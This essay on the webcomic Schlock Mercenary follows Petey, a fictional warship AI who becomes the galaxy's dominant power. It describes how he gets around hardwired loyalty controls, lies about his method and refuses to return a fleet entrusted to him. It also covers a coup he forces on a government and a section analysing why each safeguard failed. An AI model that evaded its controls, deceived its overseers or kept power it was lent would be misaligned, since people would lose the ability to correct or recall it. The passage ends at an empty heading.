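# Schlock Mercenary and Petey, the warship AI that comes to dominate a galaxy

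## The comic, its setting and the place of AI in it

*Schlock Mercenary* is a comic space opera that the American cartoonist Howard Tayler wrote, drew and published online daily from June 2000 to July 2020. It follows Tagon's Toughs, a company of mercenaries in the 31st century, and is named after one of them, Sergeant Schlock, a greenish-brown blob with a plasma cannon. Petey, another main character, is the artificial mind of a second-hand warship. When the Toughs first deal with him, he is insane, and a control aboard the ship called the loyalty switch determines whom he serves. By the end of the story he is the strongest power in the Milky Way. Tayler spread Petey's rise over many years of strips, whereas machines that take over in science fiction usually do so offstage or in a single night. Readers can therefore follow how Petey gets around his orders, where his power comes from and what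 his old shipmates say to him about it.

### Howard Tayler and the daily strip

Tayler, born in Florida in 1968, took a degree in music composition at Brigham Young University in Utah and co-founded a small record label. He then spent eleven years at Novell, a maker of networking software, rising to product line manager. In March 2000, the month a manual he had co-written for Novell's e-mail system came out, he told his wife Sandra that he thought he would take up doodling as a hobby. He recalls the remark in *Retrospective Sketchbook* (2026), a post on the comic's website, where he also calls his early art "really, really rough".

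Tayler set the official start date, 12 June 2000, retroactively. In an anniversary note, *Schlock Mercenary* (2001), he explained that he had put a week's worth of strips online in March 2000, left them alone for months, then started again in early July and back-dated the first strips to 12 June. Every strip since has carried a date, which is also its address in the online archive, so a story of several thousand instalments is fairly easy to check.

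In *Seven Years*, Tayler (2007) estimated that the comic had no more than about 150 readers in its first three months. Its audience grew more than tenfold when he joined Keenspot, a group of webcomics, in September 2000, and by June 2007 his server logs showed 35,000 to 40,000 readers a day. Money came more slowly. He told Chang, in *Webcomic relief*, a school-newspaper article from the years when he still had a day job, that $100 a month paid for his art supplies "and nothing else". For four years he worked seventy to ninety hours a week between his job and the comic.

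Howard Tayler left Novell in September 2004. In *Approaching The End*, Sandra Tayler (2020) recalls that his last day came only a few days after the decision, because his employer saw no point in holding him to two weeks' notice. She remembers then lying on the couch and feeling the responsibility for the house and children like a physical weight. The comic supported the couple and their four children for the next sixteen years. The strips were always free to read, and Howard told readers in *RANDOM ACCESS MEMORABILIA, The Kickstarter*, which raised money for the thirteenth printed collection, that the family lived largely on these collections.

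Howard Tayler published a new strip every day for twenty years, without reruns or guest strips, according to *And That Makes Twenty* (2020), which also credits Sandra Tayler as editor and publisher and Travis Walton as colourist for more than half of the comic's run. In June 2007 Howard had the next forty-seven days of strips inked. By Sandra's account, he scripted the last few strips and began to draw them on 20 July 2020, only four days before the comic ended. He was ill by then and could barely keep up.

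The ending itself was no surprise. At the start of that year, in *2020* (2020), Tayler had announced that the "mega-arc" would close before October. He meant everything he had published on the site since Schlock enlisted, which readers can take as one continuous story in twenty books. The last strip appeared on 24 July 2020. Five of the books had earned nominations for the Hugo Award for Best Graphic Story, one each year from 2009 to 2013, though none won. (The Hugos are science fiction's best-known prizes. Tayler does have one, which he shares with his co-hosts on the podcast *Writing Excuses*.)

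The printed collections have lagged well behind the online comic. The first came out in 2006 and began at strip 1,001, now the start of Book 3, because Tayler thought that "the artwork sucks a lot harder" in the first thousand. He collected those strips later. Eighteen volumes were in print by June 2026. Howard and Sandra Tayler (2026) told backers of Book 19, *A Function of Firepower*, on 29 May that the printer had it in production and that they expected the bulk shipment at the end of July or in the first week of August. Long COVID has slowed Howard Tayler's work, and in May 2026 he had not yet opened the crowdfunding campaign for Book 20 because he was still writing its bonus stories. The daily archive has the whole main plot, but the bonus stories appear only in the printed volumes. *Yes, You Read That Correctly…*, his post on what would follow the last book, counts these stories as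 part of the comic's continuity, along with a handbook of mercenary maxims and a role-playing game.

### The setting

The first strip sets the comic's tone. In the dialogue, reproduced by the science fiction website Grand Central Arena, a recruiter tells an unnamed amorphous creature that it cannot join because it is not human, and that the company's business is "hurting people" and "breaking things". The creature pulls a plasma cannon out of its own mouth and says this sounds like its kind of fun. The recruiter asks when it can start. In the galaxy where Schlock signs up to fight, armed force is for sale, humans live among many alien species, and several kinds of Earth animal, including chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants, have enhanced minds and citizenship. The Toughs go where their contracts require, which sometimes puts a small company in the middle of a galactic war.

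Artificial intelligence of human level and above is commonplace in the comic. AIs serve as crew members, sulk and make jokes, and the question of their legal rights repeatedly causes trouble. The most important AIs for Petey's story are the ship minds, each of which runs a warship and usually shares its name. Petey's ship was built as the *Sword of Inevitable Justice* and becomes the *Post-Dated Check Loan* in the Toughs' hands, hence the name "Petey".

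Ships in the comic draw power from "annie plants", spherical reactors that turn superdense matter into energy. The same machinery manipulates gravity, which drives the ship, holds the crew to the deck, and serves as weapon and shield. The AI that runs the ship controls these systems, and with enough projectors it can use gravity very precisely. In the strip of 29 February 2004, the *Tunguska*, one of the giant warships called battleplates, can move the limbs and even single fingers of people aboard another vessel. A smaller ship has less precise control, but its AI can still use gravity on anyone aboard, so the crew has a practical reason to care whom the AI obeys.

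Fabbers, machines that can manufacture almost any object from a design, extend that reach. They are rare and expensive, but anyone who has one and the right designs can make equipment cheaply and in quantity. The Toughs use theirs to make and repair their gear. A fabber lets an AI do much of the work that would otherwise require human hands and somebody else's factory.

When the comic begins, ships travel between the stars through wormgates, large artificial wormholes controlled by an ancient species, the F'Sherl-Ganni, whom everyone calls the Gatekeepers. The teraport destroys their monopoly and upsets the whole political order, because it moves a ship almost instantly between two points without a gate at either end. Once the design becomes open source, full-scale war spreads across the galaxy. A fleet with teraports can strike nearly anywhere without warning, but defenders can interdict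 an area against them, and a ship that tries to teraport in or out may be destroyed.

The Gatekeepers would be powerful even without their monopoly. They have built several *buuthandi*, which are balloons of solar-sail material, each about 300 million kilometres across, with a star inside. The star's light and particle wind keep the balloon inflated, and habitats hang from the inner surface as ballast. The name is short for a phrase in their language that means roughly "This was expensive to build", with the swearing removed.

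Three other powers come into Petey's story:

- The Ob'enn, who built him, look like koalas and detest every other species. Petey's hologram, the figure he shows to people when he talks to them, is an Ob'enn.
- The U.N.S. is the human government centred on the Solar System.
- The Pa'anuri (early strips spell it Paan'uri) are hostile beings of dark matter based in the Andromeda galaxy. They are the one enemy on a scale to match what Petey becomes.

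Five of the Toughs and their associates argue with Petey at length. Captain Kaff Tagon is the human commander of the company. Kevyn Andreyasn, its munitions officer and resident mad scientist, invented the teraport drive. His sister Breya helped him bring the drive to market, led the mercenaries for a time and later became a diplomat. The Reverend Theo Fobius is the company's priest. Tayler doesn't specify his faith, but it looks more or less Christian. Ennesby is an AI who used to be a boy band and now floats in a body shaped like a maraca.

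### How the strips tell the story

A daily strip has room for only a few panels and usually has to end on a joke, so an event that would fill a chapter of a novel may get a single line of dialogue. Readers often learn of a decisive move only when a character complains about it. A narrator speaks in captions, mostly to change the scene or make fun of the characters. Tayler adds notes below many strips, often to explain physics or engineering that didn't fit in the panels.

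The *Schlock Mercenary* strip of 16 July 2020, which opens the epilogue, shows the division of labour. The caption reads "Five days and a couple of hours later..." and the company's doctor reports that the scans have found nothing wrong with her patient, who is only sleeping. A reader would take the caption for ordinary comic vagueness. In the note, Tayler gives the interval as exactly 7,340 minutes, or five days, two hours and twenty minutes. He chose it because this was the 7,340th daily strip, so the story jumps ahead by one minute for every day the comic had run. (By the same count the last strip, eight days later, is number 7,348.)

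The plot doesn't depend on that sum, but Tayler treats his inventions in much the same way. He likes to have a number or a mechanism behind the gag, and he often explains it. The strip of 9 March 2002, for instance, comes with an explanation that a *buuthandi* survives the "mood swings" of its star because control cables and millions of square kilometres of slack sail take up the changes. Tayler usually gives Petey's powers a source and a limit too, which is part of what makes Petey's rise worth following in detail.

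The notes are also a better guide to fact than the dialogue, because characters in the comic lie, boast and guess. Petey is especially hard to get a straight answer from. In the *Schlock Mercenary* strip of 20 January 2013, a briefing has just ended and Schlock shouts at the empty air, sure that Petey can hear him. Petey does hear him, and when Schlock demands to know what he is playing at, Petey replies that if "playing at" means "involving myself in", the answer is "everything". He adds that Schlock really wants to know the ulterior motive behind his offer of a comfortable retirement for the captain and the whole company. The exchange is funny but slightly chilling, because Petey is by this time a very great power making a generous offer to old friends, and the friend who knows his habits assumes there must be a catch. When Petey explains his own motives, his explanation is evidence of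 what he wants his listener to believe, though it may also be true.

### Petey's career in outline

The dates are those of the strips, not of the calendar inside the story.

- **Early strips, before the end of 2002:** The Toughs take over a second-hand Ob'enn warship. A gruesome mutiny has driven its mind mad and left it withdrawn from the world, and the company coaxes it back to sanity.
- **2002:** A number of ship AIs join for the first time into a single mind, the Fleetmind.
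- **From 2005:** Petey dominates the Fleetmind. The core generator, a power source built around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, gives him energy on a scale that no ordinary fleet can match.
- **January 2013:** He offers Tagon's company its comfortable retirement, and Schlock suspects a trick.
- **By July 2020:** The Fleetmind has become a state with living citizens, the Plenipotent Dominion, and Petey is the strongest power in the galaxy when the story ends.

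## How Petey escapes obedience and takes control of a fleet

The Ob'enn built Petey to obey them, and he never breaks that part of his programming. Mutineers switch off one layer of it before the Toughs meet him. He gets around the other layer by growing an Ob'enn body, so Ob'enn ships have to obey him. He builds the fleet that makes him a galactic power by keeping warships that the U.N.S. hands over in the 2005 strips for the war against the Pa'anuri.

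### The loyalty switch and what lies beneath it

The loyalty switch can turn off an Ob'enn warship AI's allegiance to the Ob'enn fleet, but no switch can turn off its deeper bias toward the Ob'enn as a species, which is part of the hardware. Tayler had already joked about the hardware in the strip of 30 June 2002, in which Tagon comes back aboard and asks whether Petey has lost weight, because his head looks smaller. Petey replies that "hard-wired algorithms" determine how his hologram looks. Since he can't choose his own appearance, he probably can't choose much else that the Ob'enn cared about.

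Petey tells his shipmates the rest of the story, a mutiny, in the Sunday strips of 6 and 13 October 2002. While the ship's fleet allegiance was switched on, it took priority over any single officer. An Ob'enn named Ghen, apparently the ship's captain, was plotting with soldiers of another species, the Kssthrata, to betray the fleet. The ship had told him that it would kill everyone aboard before letting that happen. But the switch for the fleet allegiance was in the captain's own secret closet, which weakened what otherwise seems a decent precaution against a treacherous captain.

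In the strip of 13 October, the Kssthrata leader, the Foretooth, gets into the closet. Petey realizes too late that he is after the switch, since the only other thing of value there is the captain's alcohol, which the Kssthrata are unlikely to want. The switch clicks to standby, and the Foretooth reports that the AI is "offline, and unallied".

Petey explains that even as an unallied warship, he still had "hardwired racial leanings" and couldn't override direct orders from an Ob'enn commander. The fleet no longer had a claim on him, so nothing aboard outranked Ghen. Ghen reminded Petey of his threat to kill everybody and asked whether he could use that level of violence against the Ob'enn who were still resisting the Foretooth's troops. Petey could, and when he had finished, only the mutineers were alive. They had nearly twenty thousand corpses to get rid of.

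The ship's bias toward the Ob'enn protected whichever Ob'enn gave the orders and did nothing for the rest, though a bias toward a whole species might have made it hesitate before killing thousands of them. Ghen could not have used the ship with its fleet allegiance on, and Petey might have refused him if the bias had been removed too. The mutineers therefore needed to remove the allegiance and keep the bias, and only the allegiance had a switch.

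### Haunted plumbing and an order not to think

The mutineers shoved the bodies into the ship's plumbing, then wondered why the water wouldn't flow. To clear the blockage, they tried to blow everything through to the recyclers with a high-pressure air line. A voice from the pipes said, "Your souls are mine!" The Foretooth asked the captain whether ships of this class usually had disembodied voices in their plumbing.

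The likely explanation is disgusting and rather silly, namely compressed air passing through a great many dead throats. Petey had done the killing himself, though, and he took the noise for a haunting. He went mad and tried to destroy himself. The Toughs acquired that mind along with the ship. (Wiping it and starting again was not a simple way out, since the comic treats it as an open question whether that would be murder.)

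Tagon's remedy was to order Petey not to think about what happened after the air line went in. Petey obeyed, but he hadn't come to terms with it. His sanity depended on the same obedience that had made him a mass killer, and it would last only until someone with a better claim to his obedience than a human captain, such as any Ob'enn commander, countermanded the order.

An Ob'enn was already aboard, among the refugees the Toughs had taken on from a Gatekeeper prison earlier in 2002. The refugees were gate-clones, duplicates that the Gatekeepers had made of travellers passing through the wormgates. In his note to the strip of 25 October 2002, Tayler invites readers to find the Ob'enn in an earlier picture. In the strip, an Ob'enn admiral tells Tagon that this agent has suborned the ship's AI, "which now prefers to answer to us". The Toughs have disabled Petey, but the Ob'enn control the drive,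 the life support and the weapons, and they expect to have him running again shortly. The admiral promises on his honour that the crew will live for at least forty-five minutes if they surrender.

The Ob'enn made a mistake by switching Petey on. According to Ovalkwiki, a fan-maintained encyclopaedia of the comic, the ship and its AI self-destruct in the strip of 31 October 2002, after the gate-cloned Ob'enn invalidates Tagon's order. He had the authority to cancel the order, which was all that kept the ship from self-destructing, but he presumably had no idea what it was for. In the next day's strip, Schlock wakes from what he takes for a bad dream about his spaceship exploding, and Tagon tells him it really happened.

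### A body the ships have to obey

Petey returns at the end of August 2004 as what looks like a rogue AI set on destroying the Ob'enn. According to Ovalkwiki, his aim was milder, to force them to give up their xenophobic wars. In the 29 August strip, he gives his old friends an account, plausible on its face, of how he managed it. He says he used a fabber to grow new AI brains of his own kind, which the comic calls "PD" brains after the ship's initials.

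A week later, Kevyn realizes the story is false. Tayler explains Kevyn's reasoning in the note to the strip of 5 September 2004. Kevyn had seen inside the fabber, and all the blocks the Ob'enn had built into it were still there. He could see no way to grow an AI in it that wouldn't be loyal to the Ob'enn.

He then worked backwards from the result. The simplest way to take over a ship of Petey's old class is to throw the loyalty switch "and BE an Ob'enn". The military medical gear on Petey's ship could have grown an Ob'enn body, and equipment that the crew called the Magic Cryokit was already known to be able to put an AI inside a skull. Together, they gave Petey a living Ob'enn body with a brain that was more than organic.

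Petey had in effect repeated the mutiny, but he did it alone. Ghen and the Foretooth had needed each other, one to give the orders and the other to get at the switch, and Petey could do both. The ships' hardware obeyed Ob'enn commanders, and Petey was now one because he had recently grown himself an Ob'enn body, so he could take the ships over without any of them malfunctioning or rebelling.

According to the comic's fan wiki on Fandom, Petey had a kinder motive for making the living copy, which was to become permanently sane. The wiki also says the copy survived the explosion in a mini-tank and was picked up by an Ob'enn ship, the *Scepter of Unrelenting Pain*. If that is right, he built the body as a cure and only later found out how well it worked as a key. Kevyn's deduction doesn't settle the question of motive, because it depends on what the equipment could do, not on what Petey wanted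 from it. It also doesn't explain why he lied. He may have lied partly because the true method was very easy to copy, since anyone who could reach the switch and had a cooperative Ob'enn could try it.

Tayler's note adds that there are now several organic Peteys, which he calls "a little daunting". This makes it hard to say whether the Petey of 2004 is the one the Toughs used to know. The original mind lived in the hardware of a ship that blew up. Ovalkwiki says that Petey "survived his own self-destruction", while Fandom describes the same event as the survival of a copy. Ovalkwiki's reading has some support, since he has the old memories and manner and his former shipmates treat him as the person they knew, but the other organic Peteys could presumably say the same for themselves. At most one of them can be the original, and quite possibly none is. The characters don't dwell on this for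 long, and it matters more to the plot that killing one Petey now leaves others alive.

Petey's new body is also uncomfortable. In the strip of 9 September 2004, Breya tells him he is more mean-spirited than she remembers. Petey blames the body, since "hologram fur wasn't itchy". Schlock wonders whether shaving all the Ob'enn would make them nice. According to Tayler's note, a group of Ob'enn prisoners was shaved and observed alongside a control group, and their temper got much worse. Petey then briefly considered deleting his memory of the idea. Two years earlier he had needed Tagon's order to keep a thought away, but he can apparently now do this himself, and no Ob'enn can countermand him.

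### The first Fleetmind, May to August 2002

Breya had come that day to ask Petey whether he still had "gestalts", or stored minds, from the Fleetmind. Her ship's AI, Athens, was dead, and she couldn't grow another without replacing all the hardware. More than two years earlier, when Petey was still Tagon's ship and some months before he blew up, he had already been part of a mind made of many warships.

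The fleet mind forms during a war with the Gatekeepers. The strip of 28 April 2002 brings the Toughs into an uncharted star system where Petey counts more than 1,200 capital ships, amid destruction on a scale that none of the species present has on record. Vast numbers of occupied prison modules are falling through the system. The ships have orders to rescue the prisoners, but nobody has specified how. In the strip of 5 May, some 1,200 ship minds join into one over the comic's faster-than-light network. The merger takes about a second and is complete before any officer knows of it.

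The strip of 12 May covers the joined mind's first hour. The mind has at most twenty-eight days to save 950 million objects scattered among billions of others. Warships without fabrication gear act as spotters, while Petey, some 300 carriers and about twenty factory ships start making "terapedoes", missiles with teraport drives. In four seconds, a terapedo jumps into a module and then jumps with it into a safe orbit. The narrator says the work needs fifteen hundred terapedoes.

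The arithmetic works, though Tayler has rounded a little in the Fleetmind's favour. Twenty-eight days contain about 2.4 million seconds, enough for one terapedo to make some 605,000 rescues, so fifteen hundred of them could move about 907 million modules. The Fleetmind doesn't trust the deadline, however, and keeps its fabbers running round the clock. One of her people tells Breya, the admiral at this point, that all the prisoners will be in safe orbits within three days and that nearly a hundred thousand terapedoes will be at work in the final hours.

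The admiral also hears that the fabbers have been using scrap for material. She is asked whether she had any special emotional attachment to her custom transport, which implies that they have used that too. This is about as sinister as the first Fleetmind gets. It pursues its assigned purpose faster and better than any human staff could, and she learns the details afterwards.

In the next day's strip, dated 13 May, Petey puts the number of prisoners at between twenty and forty billion, or very roughly twenty to forty in each module. Tagon asks why they don't simply take them aboard. Petey answers that they have "a mere twelve hundred ships", and when Tagon wants help with the maths, Petey says that the captain would have to share his cabin. Petey is respectful throughout, and Tagon at once orders the expedition that Petey had proposed in his opening line.

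This Fleetmind seems to have ended with the alliance it belonged to. By the strip of 18 August 2002, only 70 percent of the "first alliance" navy survives, and a swarm of munitions is herding it into a killing zone. Petey is badly damaged. He has been causing what the narrator calls "collateral damage in unconscionable amounts", and has just used an inhabited Gatekeeper habitat as a shield. The rescuer is Haban II, an ally who has caught three of the drones that block teraporting and thinks the fleet can jump to safety if Petey helps him dismantle them. In the same strip, Petey asks Tagon for orders. By October he is again the AI of one mercenary warship, and nobody had to force the larger mind to give up its ships. The stored gestalts that Breya asks about in 2004 are what remains of that mind.

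### The fleet that did not disband

The dated strips show one joined mind, or Fleetmind, that formed and dissolved in 2002 and another that formed in 2005 and stayed. The fan wikis conflate the two. Ovalkwiki's *Fleetmind* says that the Fleetmind consists of all the ships brought together in the war of 2002, whereas Fandom traces it to the organic Petey's career after the explosion. Ovalkwiki also differs from the strips on numbers, putting Petey's later fleet at 750-plus ships, while Petey counted twelve hundred in 2002.

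The 2005 crisis begins when Kevyn, who has travelled back from a future in which the Gatekeepers are all dead, warns of danger from the core generator. In the strip of 7 June 2005, he makes his case to a Gatekeeper vice-lord, who calls his projections "dubious at best". Kevyn offers recorded AI minds as proof, but the vice-lord finds it suspicious that none comes from an AI under Gatekeeper control. He says it is convenient that the Gatekeepers who could have supplied one are all dead. Kevyn answers that it would be convenient to kill the vice-lord and find someone else to talk to.

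The vice-lord turns out to be wrong about the danger, but the objection is fair. Someone who doesn't know whose orders an AI was under can't put much trust in its testimony, and Petey's history is an excellent reason to ask about those orders.

When persuasion fails, Petey's side mind-rips a Gatekeeper, taking what the Gatekeeper knows by force. It is one of the uglier things anyone does to save the galaxy. Petey's side treats an unwilling person's mind as something to open and read, much as the Ob'enn had treated Petey's.

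The U.N.S. then hands over its ships. According to Ovalkwiki, it authorises the creation of a Fleetmind for the war against the Pa'anuri, with Petey as "a key personality". The humans in charge now know what a Fleetmind is and agree to have one, whereas in 2002 the officers found out only after the ships had joined.

Petey soon looks like more than a key personality. In the strip of 4 July 2005, a company of Marines abducts the Project Director from Station Gasht01. They use a code based on "Jack and the Beanstalk", in which the director is the Goose. When their escape by the beanstalk fails, they call for magic beans and for permission to "sell another Cow", evidently something command is sorry to lose. The narrator credits the plan to the "P.D.-led" Fleetmind, calling it inarguably the greatest military mind in the galaxy. The last caption adds that even the foul-ups were part of the plan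 and that "Petey expected those fireworks". Within one strip, the narrator goes from crediting the Fleetmind to naming Petey alone.

The battle with the Pa'anuri begins in the strip of 15 July. The Fleetmind, which still speaks as "we", infers from the enemy's coordination that they can communicate faster than light on a band it can't observe. While under fire, it begins to build a theory of dark-matter particles. It wins but loses 35 percent of the fleet, having planned for losses since the strip of 4 July. An ordinary navy might have retreated well before losing that much, and its commanders would have had to order individual crews and ship minds to their deaths.

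In the strip of 24 July, with the enemy beaten, the Fleetmind refuses to disband. It has "congealed around one dominant personality", in the phrase that Ovalkwiki quotes, and that personality is Petey's. An admiral could in principle have recalled each of the hundreds of separate minds that the U.N.S. had given up, but they are now a single mind that has already refused to disband.

### Why each safeguard failed

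The Ob'enn used the fleet allegiance to protect themselves against a disloyal captain, but they put the switch for it where the captain could reach it. Their second protection, the hardwired bias, was meant to keep warships in Ob'enn hands, but it checked only the commander's species. This worked only while every Ob'enn was born one and wanted what the Ob'enn fleet wanted. Ghen did not want what the fleet wanted, and Petey was not born an Ob'enn.

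Unlike the other restraints, the blocks in the fabber held. If Kevyn was right, Petey could not use that machine to grow minds free of loyalty to the Ob'enn. But the ship also carried medical equipment that could grow an Ob'enn, and its designers evidently hadn't considered that it could be used to make commanders.

Tagon's order failed because he took aboard a passenger with more authority over Petey than he had. He could have prevented this only by screening the refugees by species in the middle of a rescue. Giving Petey a way to stay sane that didn't depend on an order would also have helped.

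In 2002 the officers had only the wording of their orders, "rescue the prisoners", to restrain the ships. Joining minds was a permissible and very effective way to carry them out, and a human who wanted to object had about a second to do so. In 2005 the U.N.S. did get to decide beforehand, but it could get its ships back afterward only if the Fleetmind consented. The admirals had some reason to expect that it would, since the last Fleetmind had saved billions of people and then gone away. But that Fleetmind had lost its war and had never had Petey in charge.

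## What Petey does with his power and who can restrain him

After the summer of 2005, Petey's power supply matters more than the size of his fleet. The core generator gives him enough energy to teraport whole navies into another galaxy. A character in the last book calls it the largest single source of power within two and a half million light years. The distance is an important qualification because the Pa'anuri also have a generator in Andromeda, which is about that far away.

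Petey mainly wants to win the war against the Pa'anuri. In the *Schlock Mercenary* strip of 8 August 2006, he tells Breya that the Pa'anuri have wiped out every technological race in Andromeda over 6.3 million years by blowing up stars, and that they would do the same in the Milky Way if they regained a foothold there. According to the Schlock Mercenary Wiki on Fandom, he also tries to steer the galaxy's people away from "more destructive paths".

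This second aim is why Petey offers the Toughs a comfortable retirement in January 2013. He tells Schlock that he wants to take "a band of career sociopaths out of circulation". Schlock doesn't realise that this describes the Toughs, so he volunteers at once and asks whom to shoot.

### Hired help, argument and force

Petey had hired the same sociopaths eight years earlier. In the strip of 11 September 2004, during his campaign against the Ob'enn, he offers Tagon cash and equipment for jobs that need a "personal touch". Tagon accepts as soon as he hears that Petey can pay. According to the Schlock Mercenary Wiki, Petey passed off his fleet as the navy of an "Alliance of Sophonts", a supposed coalition of organic nations, and part of the Toughs' job was to pose as its troops.

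Ennesby is harder to recruit. In the strip of 19 November 2005, he suspects Petey of tricking him into service. Petey tries to reassure him by saying that if he wanted to trick Ennesby, he would simply rebuild him. He says his fabbers are so precise that Tagon would never notice, even if Kevyn took the copy apart. Ennesby asks how he can know that this hasn't already happened, and that he isn't a copy "programmed to feel rebellious". Petey replies that servants he had made himself would argue much less, but Ennesby distrusts this answer too ("I bet you'd like me to THINK that").

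Petey's reply is decent evidence, since someone who builds a servant usually wants obedience, but it conflicts with his boast. A copy good enough to fool Tagon would have to argue as much as Ennesby does, so Ennesby can't tell from his arguing whether he is the original or the copy. He has to take Petey's word for it, as does anyone else who deals with a mind that can build a perfect replacement.

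In the strip of 12 December 2005, Petey tells the assembly of Qlaviql that its Sacred Charter permits the removal of an assembly that doesn't adhere to it, and puts the members on probation for ten minutes. When the Principal of Thrice protests that ten minutes isn't very long, Petey advises spending less of it talking. Tayler explains in a note that the charter is more than 800 years old and that nobody has invoked the probation clause for several generations. Petey's case depends partly on the precedent of General Beekro, who replaced an earlier Principal in a coup and then declared that the probation had begun two days before, when the first shots were fired. The precedent is real, but it would support anyone with enough force to seize power.

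The ten minutes end badly for the assembly. In the dialogue on *Fridge / Schlock Mercenary*, a page of TV Tropes, the fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, Petey warns the members that anyone who stays in the building will die, and that he and his robots will die with them. He risked less than they did, because he had several bodies by then. Afterwards, a Qlaviql captain accuses him of murdering the government to install the captain in its place. Petey prefers "removed from office", which he says has "a less criminal ring to it".

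Petey doesn't bother with legal arguments when he deals with hostile fleets. According to the Schlock Mercenary Wiki, he "drafted" some of the galaxy's more aggressive forces, including the Tohdfraug and a group of Kestronian insurgents, by teraporting them to Andromeda, where they had to fight the Pa'anuri. The Tohdfraug were attempting genocide when they entered the story, according to TV Tropes' *Schlock Mercenary / Tropes G to N*. Moving them removed a threat from the Milky Way and gave Petey a garrison in Andromeda.

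Petey also arranges for different peoples to live together in Andromeda, with mixed prospects. In the strip of 16 August 2006, a creature called the Squid explains the plan to a native of an ocean world there who has just learned what stars are. Newcomers will build cities on the shores and live there as friends. The "Sky-Bear", evidently Petey in his Ob'enn form, has decided that the "Dry Ones" will trade tools for fish until they are willing to shovel enough excrement to grow their own food. A passing Qlaviqlian calls the pair "seafood". The native can ask how long the arrangement will last, but seems to have had no say in it.

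### A state without elections

People come to Petey's cities willingly. By the time of the last war, the Plenipotent Dominion has eight billion residents from more than two hundred thousand worlds, according to the Schlock Mercenary Wiki. That averages about 40,000 people per world, so the Dominion is a nation of minorities. Its 150 cities, each with some fifty million people, at first hung above a lifeless planet near the galactic core, shielded against radiation bursts that would otherwise have killed everyone in them.

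Petey holds no elections. He believes that people who agitate for democracy rarely want it for its own sake and instead expect it to deliver a particular policy. When they demonstrate, he interviews them to learn which policy they want and, if he sees merit in it, hires the ringleaders as civil servants to carry it out. Many elected governments treat protesters worse, but Petey decides which complaints have merit, and his method does nothing for citizens who object that nobody can vote him out. He presumably knows that hiring the ringleaders also removes the most capable organisers from the opposition.

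His law has the same gap. In the strip of 16 July 2006, he presides as judge while the Toughs fight extradition to Celeschul, whose police have made a strong case against them. Their lawyer, Massey Reynstein, argues that the court must also decide whether justice there would be consistent with local law. That means Fleetmind law, which nobody on the defence side knows. Massey expects Celeschul and the U.N.S. to bury his clients somewhere, so he asks whether Fleetmind law allows a prisoner to "completely disappear". Petey asks whether Massey would continue his defence if the answer were yes, and Massey replies, "We are so screwed."

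Ten years later, Petey at least follows his own law. In the strip of 20 November 2016, he wants to smash a planet-sized artifact into scrap and give the scrap away, but under the Dominion's statutes it belongs to Captain Murtaugh, a mercenary who hadn't known she owned it. Petey could have kept quiet. Instead, he offers to buy it for a book of Dominion coupons "worth two planets, easy". Murtaugh gets a hearing and an offer, although Petey wrote the law and printed the coupons.

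### The ambassador's protest

The U.N.S. had the best claim against Petey but the least power to press it. When he kept the fleet in 2005, the U.N.S. lost thirty-two battleplates and more than a hundred other capital ships, according to the Schlock Mercenary Wiki. It fired Breya as an admiral, made her its ambassador to the Fleetmind and became one of the first governments to recognise Petey's fleet as a sovereign power. Recognition gave the U.N.S. a government to complain to, but it also meant treating the theft of its navy as a dispute between states.

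Breya lodged a formal protest in January 2006 and met Petey, in the flesh, aboard his habitat *Prime Directive*. Petey went on much as before, and in May he formally claimed the galactic core and showed that he could hold it. In August the kidnapped Tohdfraug were still at their posts, and Breya told him that the threat from the Pa'anuri "doesn't make it okay" to abduct people. Petey replied that she was absolutely right and that they should free the Tohdfraug immediately.

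Petey probably risked little by offering to release the Tohdfraug. TV Tropes lists them among the comic's reformed villains, apparently devoted to protecting the helpless, and quotes their admiral telling Petey, "We've failed you. We've failed them." They may therefore have already taken up his cause when he made the offer. Their conversion doesn't refute Breya's objection, because soldiers stranded in another galaxy, with one protector and one way home, have strong reasons to adopt that protector's view.

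Other U.N.S. officers have no more success restraining Petey. TV Tropes describes an exchange in which Kevyn works out that Petey has attacked an entire star system as a feint, to draw off a single battleplate and escort his friends out with "minimal collateral damage". A U.N.S. boarder objects that those words and "entire star system" don't belong in the same sentence. Breya could tell Petey that he was wrong, and he would listen politely, but neither she nor her government could make him stop.

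### Theo's argument about unused power

If nobody outside can stop Petey, a good deal depends on his conscience, which the Reverend Theo examines in the strip of 30 July 2006. Petey asks what is on Theo's mind, and Theo asks why a god would need to be told. Petey answers that if he announced Theo's thoughts and answered questions before Theo asked them, they wouldn't really be talking. He holds back an ability because using it would leave the other person with nothing to do, which is already his main argument on a small scale.

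Petey then admits that he knows more than he lets on and can do more than he is doing. Theo concludes that Petey has decided, through inaction, to let evil, injustice and suffering continue. Petey says that he has decided to let freedom of choice continue, and that mortals keep choosing the evil. Believers have long defended God in this way, so it is funny that here a warship makes the argument and a priest objects. Theo then argues more narrowly that if Petey doesn't *ask* mortals to choose more wisely, he shares their responsibility. Petey replies that Theo has agreed to share, which is "a good start".

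Petey has a strong defence against the broad charge. To prevent every wrong, he would have to overrule everybody all the time, and he knows what it is like to have no choice but to obey. But when he says that mortals "keep choosing" evil, he treats them as one person. The victims of a massacre didn't choose it, and by staying out he preserves only the killers' freedom. He also doesn't always stay out. When the Tohdfraug were choosing genocide, he took that choice away from them, and most people would say he was right. He evidently thinks some choices are bad enough to stop, but he doesn't tell Theo how bad they must be.

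The narrower charge is harder for Petey to answer because he would only have to ask people to choose better, which would leave them as free as they were. His retort shows only that mortals are also to blame, which Theo had granted. The difficulty for Theo is that a government advised by Petey, unlike one advised by a priest, may wonder what will happen if it declines, especially if it has heard about Qlaviql.

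Ovalkwiki's *Petey* quotes the next day's strip, in which Theo says, "Wow, you really do think you've become a god." Petey answers that he is only trying to do what he thinks a god would do in his position. Readers have connected this with *Emperor Pius Dei*, which is both the title of the seventh book and the title Petey uses as ruler. TV Tropes translates it as roughly "dutiful god" and calls it a mission statement. Ovalkwiki offers the same reading but notes that "dutiful god" would be *Pius Deus*, while *Pius Dei* is closer to "dutiful one of God". The corrected translation fits the conversation better, since Petey claims a god's duties but stops just short of claiming to be a god. Ovalkwiki also describes him as "benevolent but meddlesome and possibly megalomaniacal". "Possibly" is fair, because either a megalomaniac or a conscientious person with far too much power could have given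 Theo the same answer.

Petey sometimes counts himself among the dangers. According to TV Tropes, he is later disturbed that he can't find any other immortals, since organic immortality turned out to be so easy, and he worries that minds like his may have killed them off. He is less humble about his engineering. When another AI, Chinook, asks whether he takes credit for breaking the galactic core, he replies, "ALMOST breaking. I was very careful," a claim nobody else was in a position to check.

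### The last war

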